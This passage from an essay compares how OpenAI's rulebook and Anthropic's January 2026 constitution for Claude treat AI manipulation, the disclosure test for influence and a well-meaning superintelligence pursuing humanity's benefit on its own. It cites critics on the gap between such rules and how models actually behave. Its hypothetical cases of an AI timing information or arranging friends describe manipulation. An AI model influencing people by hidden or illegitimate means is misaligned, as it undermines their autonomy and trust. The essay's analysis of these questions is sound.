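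OpenAI had also said earlier in 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own, and cited the value of human autonomy as a reason. This rules out the well-meaning superintelligence more thoroughly than any definition of manipulation does, because such a machine starts from the goal of benefiting humanity.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, concentrates on the method of influence. It tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The timed article and the arranged friends fail this test. Janice's father would pass it,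 because he was comfortable saying what he said, although he might still have broken the rule about legitimate means.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. Timing is a hard case, since a considerate assistant and a manipulative one might both wait until Ben has seen his uncle. On Pettit's account, better examples would still leave another problem. The company can rewrite its rules, and unless the people who live with its machines have some say in the changes, they depend on the company's goodwill as well as the machine's.
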